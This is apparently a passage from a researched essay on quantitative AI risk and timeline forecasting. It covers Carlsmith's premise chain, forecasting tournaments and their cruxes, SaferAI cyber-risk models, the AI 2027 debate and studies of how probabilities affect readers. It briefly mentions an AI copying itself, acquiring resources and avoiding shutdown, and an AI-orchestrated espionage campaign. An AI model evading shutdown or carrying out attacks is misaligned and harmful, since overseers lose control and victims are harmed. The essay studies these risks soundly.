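Reviewers' estimates differed by the largest ratios on alignment and disempowerment. Thorstad, the philosopher who objects to manufactured probabilities, gave alignment difficulty 0.1% and disempowerment 0.5%. Those two answers alone lower his total by a factor of 32,000 relative to Carlsmith's. Thorstad thought APS systems were more likely by 2070 than Carlsmith did, but his total of one in five million would look like a general dismissal of AI risk if readers couldn't see his probability for each premise.

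Two other reviewers, Wallace and an anonymous one, both reached 2%, but for opposite reasons. Wallace put the chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 at 10%, and the chance of a trillion dollars of damage, if the earlier premises held, at 95%. The anonymous reviewer's figures for the same two premises were 90% and 10%. If both learned that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 and changed nothing else, Wallace's estimate would rise to about 17% and the anonymous reviewer's to only 2.5%.

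The comparison assumes that everyone understood the premises the same way. Carlsmith admits that he did not define them precisely enough for a prediction market, so some apparent disagreements may come from different readings. The superforecasters, for instance, gave APS systems an 80% chance by 2070 but AGI only 40%, and both answers can be right because the two definitions differ.

### Ten steps to 0.4%

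*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) multiplies a longer chain of ten conditional probabilities to estimate the chance of transformative AGI by 2043, and gets an even lower figure, 0.4%. The paper was an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%.

Their definition requires AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, so superhuman AI that was too expensive for most jobs would not count. They took this definition to mean that people must already be using such AI on a large scale by 2043, and therefore included a 60% chance of cheap, capable robots and a 46% chance of building enough chips and power plants. The other steps included inventing the algorithms (60%), finding a way for AI to learn faster than humans (40%) and avoiding derailment by regulation (70%) or war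 (70%).

They admit that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but say they chose general steps with few ways around them and conditioned each step's probability on the earlier steps succeeding. Their best reply to the fallacy charge is that early success can also make later steps less likely. For example, once AGI exists, frightened governments are more likely to regulate it and rival countries to start a war.

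They invited readers to substitute their own figures, and predicted that few would get above 10%:

| Change to their figures | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| No derailment by regulation, caution, war, pandemic or depression | 1.1% |
| 90% chance that AGI costs less than $25 an hour to run | 2.2% |
| The same, with a 90% chance of enough chips and power | 4.4% |
| All of these changes together | 12% |
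| Every step at 80% | 11% |

The smallest of the ten probabilities, 16% for running costs, depends on a disputed estimate of how much computation the brain does. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate between 10²⁰ and 10²¹ operations a second, whereas Cotra's central figure was 10¹⁵. They also estimate that computer hardware is about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than the brain. With Cotra's figure, most or all of that gap disappears.

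Someone who accepts Cotra's figure should probably raise the probability of the chip step too, because AI that needs less computation needs fewer chips. But even setting both steps to 90% gives only 4.4%. The low total comes partly from a claim about brains that a critic can find and challenge, partly from the strict definition, and partly from the number of steps.

### The average and the typical result

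Carlsmith and his reviewers gave one number for each premise. In 2022 a health economist addressed the same problem in an entry to another essay contest. He asked 42 survey respondents for the probability of each step towards a catastrophe from AI that escapes human control, then ran Monte Carlo simulations to find how uncertainty about the steps affected the total. Conventional averages of the answers put the risk between 10% and 50%, but more than half of the simulated results were below 3%. His best estimate was 1.6%.

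The 90% and 10% from the earlier example show how this can happen. This time, there is no shared cause, and each of the six premises is independently as likely to have a probability of 10% as 90%, which gives 64 equally likely combinations. Their average product is 1.6%, but 57 of the 64 products are below that, and the median is only 0.07%. The product is large only when all six premises have a probability of 90%, and that one combination accounts for more than half of the average.

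The essay concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world. That can be true even if the overall risk is not small. Someone betting on whether the disaster will happen should use the average of 1.6%, not the median of 0.07%. The typical result is more useful for planning research, because it shows how valuable it would be to find out which kind of world we are in. One commenter asked what would justify taking a geometric mean over possible worlds, which gives less weight to the few high-risk cases than an ordinary average does.

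The result also depends on treating the steps as independent. When the steps shared a cause, the same values of 10% and 90% gave an average of 27%. A simulation that draws each step independently can combine one person's confidence about alignment with another person's alarm about timelines, even though neither holds both views. The author acknowledged that his results required quite specific assumptions about structure. A related essay changed one of these assumptions by allowing researchers to solve alignment either before or after dangerous AI arrives, and that change alone cut the estimated risk by about a third.

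His survey did point to the same disagreement as the superforecasters' answers. Respondents who called themselves experts gave a three-in-four chance that people would fail to contain a misbehaving AI, while the others gave about even odds. The two groups mostly agreed on the other steps.

### Models of harms that already happen

Some newer models divide up risks for which there is more evidence. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), from SaferAI, starts with attack scenarios and estimates the harm each would do without AI. It breaks the attacks down using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The modellers then estimate how much each part of the risk would change if attackers used AI with given scores on two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench.

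They combine the parts in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probabilities for one quantity depend on the values of others. This solves part of the conditioning problem, because a modeller can specify that more skilful AI makes several stages of an attack easier at once, instead of relying on each expert to allow for it. They then sample randomly from the network to get a range for the total harm.

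Repeated attempts also matter more here than in Carlsmith's argument. If an attack that requires many steps has a 1% chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one of a hundred independent attacks succeeds.

Some of these inputs are better grounded, since investigators have records of past attacks and anyone can run a benchmark. But linking a benchmark score to real harm still takes judgement. For *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier SaferAI study, researchers invited twenty specialists to estimate how AI that can solve harder security puzzles would affect the chance of developing and deploying malware. Eleven accepted, and seven answered every question. The researchers fitted a curve to the answers, giving less weight to points where the experts disagreed more. Such a curve can't reveal a mistake that all seven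 experts share, though it can show how much they disagree.

The 2025 cybersecurity model also uses language models to produce some of its estimates, and compares those estimates with human ones. This makes a large network easier to fill in. But agreement between the two sets of estimates would be weak evidence that they are accurate, because language models learn from what people have already written about the subject.

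The evidence should improve as AI-assisted attacks become more common. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), SaferAI's general guide, cites Anthropic's account of what the company called the first reported espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. Researchers can compare a model's predictions with the following year's attacks and correct the link between benchmarks and harm. They can't correct an estimate of whether humanity would regain control after a trillion dollars of damage this way, and that is the premise on which Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagreed most.

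## Whether numbers help opponents find their disagreement

Carlsmith and his reviewers could see from their numbers which premises they disagreed on. But people who know where they disagree may not agree on what evidence would settle the question, and even if they do, they may not change their minds. The best evidence on how much numbers help opponents comes from projects in which both sides gave probabilities and then talked for weeks or months.

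### The 2022 persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. AI experts and superforecasters worked together on forecasts and had an incentive to share persuasive arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much.

The experts and superforecasters often agreed about the next few years, and even where they differed, the gap could be modest. For example, the experts expected AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035. But the experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. This suggests that their disagreement about extinction came mostly from something other than their expectations for the next few years.

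Some readers thought the participants had not argued properly. Scott Alexander suspected that many of them had barely encountered the arguments about extinction from AI before, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also working on a dozen other questions. One participant recalled that his team posted fewer comments as the tournament went on, and another had not noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning.

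### Eight weeks of structured argument

The institute responded with a more intensive experiment in April and May 2023, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 AI safety researchers and other specialists who were concerned about the risk. The sceptics first read a series of essays by Karnofsky. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which both had to summarise the other's view and look for the cruxes of their disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

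They forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even this small movement had little to do with the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. There were only 22 participants, and the organisers had chosen people who disagreed strongly. Less committed people might change their minds more easily.

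Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result, because by the end each side could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side did. A reader of Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed one gap. The concerned group's own list included the argument that survival requires many things to go right, but the sceptics' summary of the group's arguments left it out. The sceptics' own list began with the claim that extinction requires many things to go wrong. Soares and Carlsmith had also argued about whether to treat survival or extinction as the outcome that requires many things to happen. That choice determines which probabilities a forecaster multiplies.

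### How to score a crux

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Everyone made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of four more detailed questions. For each event, they estimated how likely it was to happen, usually by 2030, and the risk of catastrophe if it did. The organisers could then calculate the risk if it did not happen, because a consistent person's current estimate of the risk is the average of the risks with and without the event, weighted by how likely each case is.

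Rosenberg and colleagues measured what an answer would be worth to one person on a logarithmic scale. Their worked examples follow this formula:

gain from an answer = q × log(q ÷ r) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) ÷ (1 − r))

Here r is the person's estimate of the risk before learning the answer to a question, and q is the estimate afterward. The value of the question is the average gain from "yes" and "no", weighted by how likely the person thinks each answer is. Dividing that value by the gain from an oracle who reveals whether the catastrophe will happen gives a percentage.

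Suppose someone puts the risk of a catastrophe at 20% and gives a 35% chance to an event that would raise their estimate to 28%. If the event doesn't happen, the estimate falls to 15.7%. Learning whether the event happens is then worth 2.1% as much as learning from an oracle whether the catastrophe will happen. By the same measure, the most valuable question was worth about 5% for the median concerned participant and about 10% for the median sceptic.

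Two people can both learn something from the answer to a question without moving closer together, so the organisers also calculated how much each answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a sceptic and a concerned participant. The first two rows below show their invented example of a nearly perfect crux. The last two rows show the real groups' medians for one of the best cruxes they found, whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown.

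| | Chance of the event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented sceptic | 1% | 90% | 0.1% |
| Invented concerned person | 44% | 90% | 0.7% |
| Real sceptics | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Real concerned group | 25% | 25% | 23% |

The invented pair start at 1% and 40%, but they disagree only about whether the event will happen, so they will almost agree about the risk once they know. The real groups also disagreed about how likely the event was, but they would still be more than 20 percentage points apart whatever METR found. Rosenberg and colleagues expected METR's finding to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

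This is partly unavoidable, because a person's possible future estimates must average out to their present one. Someone who now says 0.1% cannot consistently see more than a 10% chance of later saying 1% or more. If METR made such a finding, the sceptics' estimate would rise tenfold, but this large change would close less than one percentage point of the gap.

### What the cruxes revealed

The two groups expected to respond to different people changing their minds. If highly respected alignment researchers changed their views by 2030, the concerned group's median would be 6%, and if they did not, it would be 32%. The sceptics would stay at 0.1% either way. They would learn most from other superforecasters changing their minds. Their median would be 1% if that happened and 0.02% if it didn't. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly expected people they trusted to change their minds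 only because of surprising new information. That is reasonable, but an opponent can't learn from it what the information would be.

The numbers did show which arguments were a waste of time. The median participant in either group would not change their estimate on learning whether the American economy had grown by more than 4% a year, or whether governments had required companies to test AI models before release. People often debate these subjects as if they bore directly on extinction. Demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would be a better way to change a sceptic's mind, since the sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments.

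Participants could agree on a question and still disagree about what the answer would show. When asked about an AI that resists shutdown, a concerned participant might picture one that defies a powerful government, while a sceptic might picture a harmless case that satisfies the wording. New regulation could lower the risk and still make a forecaster more worried, because governments might pass it only after something alarming had happened. Participants also judged each event separately, so nobody knows what they would conclude if several happened together. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues looked for better questions by interviewing 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, and collected 75.

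Forecasts about the more distant future showed more clearly where the groups disagreed. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of cognitive work by 2100 (the median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group). But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. The sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, of at least one of a set of bad outcomes in the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery.

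A large part of the dispute was about what happens after powerful AI arrives, and how soon. The headline figures of 0.12% and 20% do not show this. The longer-term questions helped the two groups find their disagreement, but no one could test the answers soon.

### The disputed inputs to Bio Anchors

The 2022 tournament also allowed an indirect comparison with Cotra, who had not debated the forecasters. The budgets for the largest training runs made the biggest difference to the date of all the inputs for which both had given figures. Cotra had based her budgets on what companies would pay for a transformative system.

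They also disagreed about how long computing would keep getting cheaper. Cotra gave weight to new technologies such as optical computing, while the forecasters stressed physical limits and shortages of rare materials. The two sides' figures for algorithmic progress are harder to compare because the tournament asked only about the efficiency of image classifiers in 2024 and 2030. To use the answers in Cotra's model, analysts had to assume that the same trend held for transformative AI until 2100.

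Kokotajlo objected that the exercise missed the main point because it left out the compute requirement, the only input he had to change in Cotra's model to get a median date of about 2030.

A researcher who had worked with the tournament's organisers replied that the other inputs still mattered to anyone who accepted Cotra's compute requirement, because using the forecasters' figures for them moved her median by about forty years. Another reader added that the requirement was the main disagreement between Kokotajlo and Cotra, who roughly agreed about everything else. Kokotajlo's date would also move later if he accepted the forecasters' budgets. But forecasters who came to agree with him about the requirement would probably expect larger budgets too, because companies would spend more if the goal were close.

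A crux therefore depends on who is arguing. Two people may already agree on the parameter that most affects a model's result but disagree about another. The comparison identified the inputs on which Cotra and the forecasters differed, but it could not show whether they agreed about the most influential one.

### The authors of AI 2027 and their critics

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* appeared in the same month as AI 2027 and predicted a much slower future. The two groups debated several times. At a two-day workshop in July 2025, Kapoor, AI 2027 co-author Thomas Larsen and AI researcher Nicholas Carlini looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

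In November 2025, members of both groups published a joint article in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. They also agreed that strong AGI, which would do virtually everything people do at least as well and more cheaply, would probably not arrive before 2029.

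The agreement is weaker than it looks because it relies heavily on the word "possible", which one person may use to mean 20% and another to mean 90%. In the joint article, Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor gave no median, though they expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. If both sides had put probabilities on the benchmark and flight-booking predictions, they might have found the near-term disagreement that the workshop missed.

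The two sides located a disagreement in words rather than numbers. AI 2027 treats high scores on benchmarks such as RE-Bench as important evidence that AI will soon automate AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor, who hold the "normal technology" view, think such scores are much weaker evidence about real work, and that AI will have to learn from slow contact with the world. Both sides accept that the "normal technology" view will have failed if strong AGI is built and widely used within a decade. This test is clear, but its result would come too late to help anyone prepare.

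Earlier tests are vaguer. A commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* recalls Narayanan saying that he would significantly change his evaluation if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Saying so in advance was useful, but one person could say that a current assistant meets this description while another points to its mistakes, and they would have no agreed number of tasks or failures to settle the question.

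In the joint article, the two groups promised to develop measurements that would distinguish between their predicted futures. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) introduced a related project in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*. Its 17 members have a range of expectations about AI, but none of them wrote AI 2027. In the project's first test, an AI agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store. The agent made two errors, one of which a person had to fix.

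Some of the same researchers later tested agents directly on AI research, giving them the central question of an unpublished paper and asking its authors to grade the results. In two cases the agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected their findings. Someone who expects a takeoff can cite the engineering, while someone who expects slow progress can cite the rejection. The test could have settled part of their disagreement only if they had said beforehand what each result would mean.

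### Predictions that have come due

AI systems reached gold-medal scores at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, five years earlier than the experts' median forecast and ten years earlier than the superforecasters'. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* says that a follow-up in September 2025 found both groups had badly underestimated progress, and that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that occurred. Epoch estimated that training GPT-4 in 2022 cost about $50 million, already more than the superforecasters had predicted for 2024.

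These misses are a good reason to trust the superforecasters less on the speed of AI progress, but a much weaker reason to expect the sceptics in the 2023 experiment to change their minds about extinction. The median sceptic put the risk of extinction at 0.12% if AI solved novel mathematical problems by 2030 and 0.10% if it didn't. The sceptics' case depended more on the difficulty of killing everyone and on the many steps between powerful AI and extinction. Because they gave these conditional estimates in advance, a critic can't fairly accuse them of ignoring later AI progress, but can still ask whether the estimates were reasonable.

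The joint article's benchmark prediction is also holding up. Kapoor and colleagues reported in 2026 that AI models had started to saturate most major benchmarks, scoring close to the maximum. Both sides had called this possible, so the result favors neither side.

### Worldviews

Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that much of the disagreement came from broader views about the world, not only views about AI. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group was more willing to trust multi-step theoretical arguments, and started from the observation that less intelligent species have often died out after a more intelligent one arrived.

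AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, describes its dispute with Narayanan and Kapoor in similar terms. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* calls their biggest disagreement "paradigmatic", because AI Futures Project expects AI to improve itself until calculations about what it can't do no longer apply. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, has a section headed "It is hard to understand one worldview when you're committed to another".

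Some parts of a worldview cannot be expressed as a parameter. *Why They Disagree* classifies the premises of people who fear AI and people who welcome it as definitional, factual, causal or moral. Estimates can help with the factual and causal premises, but two people may give different dates for AGI because they define it differently. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AGI as a property of a system together with its environment, so by their definition a laboratory alone could not produce it.

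Other parts could be written as numbers but would be hard to test. A forecaster could state how much weight to give a multi-step argument, or how strongly to favour one set of past cases over another, and the other side could see exactly how the choice affects the result. But neither side would have a measurement showing that its choice was better.

Readers of the institute's summary disagreed about what the difference over long arguments meant. One wondered whether the concerned group trusted such arguments on other subjects or only on AI, which would look like special pleading. Another thought the difference came from the debate itself, because people who predict a break with the past have to explain how it will happen, while their opponents can point to history. A third replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whoever has to make them, and that an argument is probably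 not strong enough if it fails to persuade people with good forecasting records.

That last point is weaker now that the superforecasters have done badly at forecasting AI progress, but their misses do not show that long arguments are reliable. The institute suggests studying whether people who trust such arguments about AI also trust them in other debates, and whether those people forecast more accurately. Most of the experiment's questions will resolve by 2030, but its organisers say it is still an open question how much a good record on them should count in favour of a forecast about 2100.

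## Whether numbers mislead the people who read them

The sceptics in the 2023 experiment spent a median of 80 hours on the project, but most people who come across an AI forecast spend a few minutes on it and may remember only a year or a percentage. Narayanan and Kapoor think such readers trust a number more than the same judgment in words. Researchers have tested parts of this claim, but in studies about hostage rescues, foreign policy questions and official statistics, not AI forecasts.

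### The same odds in words and in percentages

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested whether percentages make officials more willing to act on a guess. Participants read about a proposed hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to help foreign security forces, and rated their support on a seven-point scale. Some participants, chosen at random, saw the odds in words such as "likely", while the others saw percentages.

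The percentages did not make readers bolder. Among 1,458 members of the public recruited online, support was 0.45 points lower with percentages than with words. Among 208 national security officials, it was 0.10 points lower, which could easily be chance. Another 199 officials read only one version of the hostage story. Those who read percentages were less supportive than those who read words (4.52 against 5.33 on average) and more willing to wait for more information (4.11 against 3.14). Both differences are about half a standard deviation.

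This is good evidence against the simplest form of the charge, but the extra caution may have an ordinary cause. The researchers turned each word into the middle of an official range, and people don't always read the words that way. For their other experiment, they looked up what earlier studies had found people usually mean by them:

| Claim in the hostage story | In words | In numbers | Usual meaning of the words |
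|---|---|---|---|
| The hostages are at the compound | Likely | 65% | 69% |
| If so, soldiers can bring them back alive | Very likely | 80% | 85% |
| The enemy will wound or kill soldiers | Even chance | 50% | 50% |
| The raid will hurt civilians | Unlikely | 35% | 16% |

Readers who saw percentages may have been more cautious simply because they learned that the odds were worse. The percentages multiply to a 52% chance of a successful rescue, while someone who gave the words their usual meaning would put it at 59%. The percentages also imply more than twice the risk to civilians. A scale printed under the story may have corrected some of this difference.

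*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) describes a misunderstanding before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. The American military chiefs privately gave the invasion about a 30% chance of success, but they wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance", and he took this to mean that the odds were good.

The hostage experiment differs from the AI case in two ways. Both versions of the story stressed that the analysts' judgments were subjective and relied on incomplete information, but a person who hears only "2052" doesn't get that warning. The researchers also compared a number with a word, whereas critics of Bio Anchors object to the long calculation behind the number.

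### People who produce the numbers

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser found more support for a different worry. They asked the 208 officials and 1,561 members of the public 35 questions, such as how likely it was that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some people answered in percentages and others chose from seven phrases. The researchers then converted all the answers to the same seven levels, so that percentages had no advantage from being more precise.

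The people who used percentages were less accurate. Their Brier scores, which measure squared error, were 14% higher among the officials and 11% higher among the public. Their answers were also more extreme. Officials who used percentages gave answers that were on average 26 points away from 50%, compared with 19 points for officials who used phrases. Interpreting the phrases in two other ways reduced the difference in accuracy to between 4% and 8%. The better half of each group showed no significant difference.

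Overconfidence matters for AI forecasting models because the people who build them have to estimate many parameters. If they are too sure of each one, the simulation's range of dates will be too narrow, however many times they run it. Lifland sensibly responds by widening the model's range by hand. Training may also help. Friedman (2025) studied 1,894 national security officials and reports in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

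Percentages can also hold information that words lose. The Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, collected 888,328 forecasts on 380 questions about world politics between 2011 and 2015. Friedman and colleagues rounded those forecasts to imitate vaguer language and calculated how much the Brier scores rose:

| Forecasters | Seven equal levels | Three levels | Two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
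| All | 1.9% | 12% | 31% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 6% | 15% |
| Trained, working in groups | 3.3% | 18% | 49% |
| Superforecasters | 40% | 236% | 562% |

Rounding increased the superforecasters' errors by such large percentages partly because those errors were small to begin with. If someone gives 98% to an event that happens, rounding the forecast to 75% multiplies the squared error by about 150. But every group lost accuracy when the researchers rounded its forecasts to two or three levels, so the finer numbers contained knowledge that the rounding removed.

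This result doesn't conflict with the experiment on officials. That experiment removed the finer detail before scoring, and its worst performers accounted for most of the drop in accuracy. The tournament forecasters, by contrast, were volunteers who had each made at least 25 forecasts in a year.

The average tournament forecast was made 76 days before its question closed. Cotra's median was thirty years ahead, more than 140 times as far, so we can't infer from the tournament that the difference between 2050 and 2052 means anything. But the case for numbers, even rough ones, is stronger for risk. On a seven-word scale, the superforecasters and AI experts in the 2022 persuasion tournament would both have called extinction from AI "remote", which would have hidden the eightfold difference between their estimates from readers.

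### An equation that meant nothing

The laundering charge is mostly about how a method looks, and one small experiment comes closer to testing the effect of looks. Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, gave 200 Americans with postgraduate degrees the abstracts of two published papers, one on food sharing and the other on how a criminal record affects job seekers. He added a sentence to one of the two abstracts, chosen at random. The sentence came from an unrelated paper and contained an equation that made no sense in the abstract. The participants rated the quality of each study from 0 to 100.

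| Field of degree | People | Average gain from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 points |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The overall gain is small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The effect was at least as strong among experienced readers, who had read more than a hundred research reports. Eriksson also cites a 2008 study in which irrelevant neuroscience made explanations of behaviour more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists.

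Critics of AI forecasting models can fairly cite this result, but it is weak evidence. It comes from one online experiment, and when researchers repeat published experiments, the effects average about half the original size. Participants judged the quality of research, and may not have believed its conclusions any more strongly. The equations in Bio Anchors, unlike the sentence added in the experiment, affect the answer. Still, the experiment suggests that engineers who read such a model can probably discount the mathematics, while officials and journalists trained in other fields may give it some unearned credit.

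### Ranges and caveats

Forecasters accused of misleading readers usually point out that they published a range. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested how a range affects readers. In their first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. The unemployment text said that 1,484,000 people were out of work. One group saw only this estimate, a second also saw a range from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third read that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

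| | Estimate alone | With a range | With the vague caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

Readers noticed the range, but it had no significant effect on trust. The vague caveat reduced trust in the number by about three-quarters of a standard deviation. In a second experiment, trust in the number followed the same pattern, but this time the caveat did not reduce trust in the writers.

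In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test on 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care, and some also saw a range of 10% to 34%. The range slightly lowered trust in the number and did not affect trust in its source. A further study of 2,309 people found the same small effect for projections of future deaths. But Kerr and colleagues also cite another study in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths had less trust in scientists generally. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier research, reports that between 8% and 20% of people in several studies saw ranges as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence.

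Giving a range barely lowers readers' trust, so on the whole forecasters have little reason to fear that it will damage their credibility. But critics of AI models worry that readers trust the models too much, and a range does little to solve that problem.

In the second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues also halved the range for some readers and doubled it for others, which made no significant difference to how uncertain the number seemed. They suggest that readers had no context for judging what counted as wide. A range of 71,000 on either side of an unemployment figure is hard to picture, and a range of decades may be easier. Still, a reader could notice that Cotra gave a range without realizing that it ran from 2031 to beyond 2100.

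A range also describes only one kind of uncertainty. Kerr and colleagues separate doubt about a number from doubt about the evidence behind it, the latter of which communicators usually express as a list of caveats. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, similarly distinguish the probability that a judgment is true from the analyst's confidence in reaching it. Statisticians calculate the range around an unemployment figure from a survey, but in a model of AI timelines or risk, the ends of the range may be guesses too, and readers can't tell this from the range alone.

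### Open Philanthropy and the thirty-year median

Open Philanthropy published Bio Anchors and was also one of its most important readers, since it had money to spend on AI safety. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), Yudkowsky asked people who knew the organisation to correct his view of it. He believed that before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, a median timeline of thirty years or more and a risk of ruin under 10% had controlled its grants. He recalled its staff telling him that Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports represented the views that would determine whether his institute, MIRI, got funding.

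One researcher who had worked at a centre funded by Open Philanthropy agreed about what the organisation had believed. If he had to give a single view for the whole organisation around 2020, it would be a median of about thirty years until AI arrived and a 10% risk from it. But he doubted that this had much effect on grants for technical research, because people who expect to have more influence if AI comes soon will focus on that case anyway.

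Cotra's report gave transformative AI about a 15% chance of arriving by 2036. Suppose, for example, that a grant would do ten times as much good if AI arrived by then as it would if AI arrived later. The early case contributes 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 to the grant's expected value, and the late case contributes 0.85 × 1 = 0.85. The early case therefore accounts for nearly two-thirds of the expected value despite its 15% probability. Moving the median arrival date from 2050 to 2060 would hardly change the grant's expected value if the 15% stayed the same.

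The best evidence that Open Philanthropy reasoned like this is a statement Karnofsky published in 2016, four years before Bio Anchors. He put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years above 10%, and wrote that without this belief the cause would probably still have been a focus, but a lower priority. Another commenter argued that most of the organisation's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at shorter timelines and higher risks than its supposed medians. These are recollections, and a list of grants sorted by how soon AI would have to arrive for each to be useful would be a better test.

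Yudkowsky was not satisfied, and compared the organisation to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship who announces a 10% chance of it sinking within a week. On this view, stating the small probability does harm even if whoever states it acts on it, because it reassures everyone else. His critic replied that the well-dressed passenger was also one of the main people preparing for an early sinking. Neither had evidence about how other readers had reacted.

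The evidence for Yudkowsky's older charge, that institutions get reports whose conclusions don't surprise them, is mixed. The researcher recalled that Open Philanthropy's reports gave quite different dates. The report on semi-informative priors, which used very general assumptions, gave much later dates than Bio Anchors, and Davidson's takeoff model gave much earlier ones. An organisation that only wanted to confirm its existing view would probably not have paid for all three.

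But Davidson's report appeared two months after ChatGPT, when early dates had become more respectable. The researcher did not think the timing reflected bias, because such reports took more than a year and needed extensive outside review, and a cautious bureaucracy could not have changed course in two months. That is a persuasive defence of the report's contents, but there may still have been a subtler bias in whom the organisation hired. Even Davidson's median of 2043 was twenty years away.

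Other recollections suggest that reputation mattered more than any model. One commenter recalled a confidential talk in 2018 where people close to Open Philanthropy said they took short timelines seriously but did not want this known. They feared that others would conclude that AI was important without seeing that it was dangerous. Outsiders who read only the published median would then have thought the whole group less worried than it was. The researcher also thought that some communities had deferred heavily to Open Philanthropy, mainly because they regarded its staff as good thinkers. If he is right, much of the authority of "2050" came from the people behind it, and a plain statement of their opinion might have been nearly as influential.

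### The year in the title of AI 2027

AI 2027 explains in the first footnote on its front page that the scenario depicts "something like our mode" and that the authors' median date for AGI is somewhat later. The mode is the most likely year. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the rest spread thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 is only 30%.

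Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when the story appeared, and Lifland's was 2031. Kokotajlo says the team considered moving the story back a year, but that would have taken a lot of work without changing its lessons. He posted about his later median on social media and explained the difference between mode and median in an interview with the journalist Kevin Roose. He did not expect people to make much of it.

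Even attentive readers misunderstood AI 2027's forecast. One writer who covered titotal's critique reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median to 2028 because of events after publication, and Kokotajlo corrected him. In the 2025 discussion of Open Philanthropy, a commenter listed AI 2027 among prominent forecasts that would deserve blame if AGI came much later, and cited only its name as evidence of its date. The title doesn't give a median, and many people who repeat the title have never seen the footnote.

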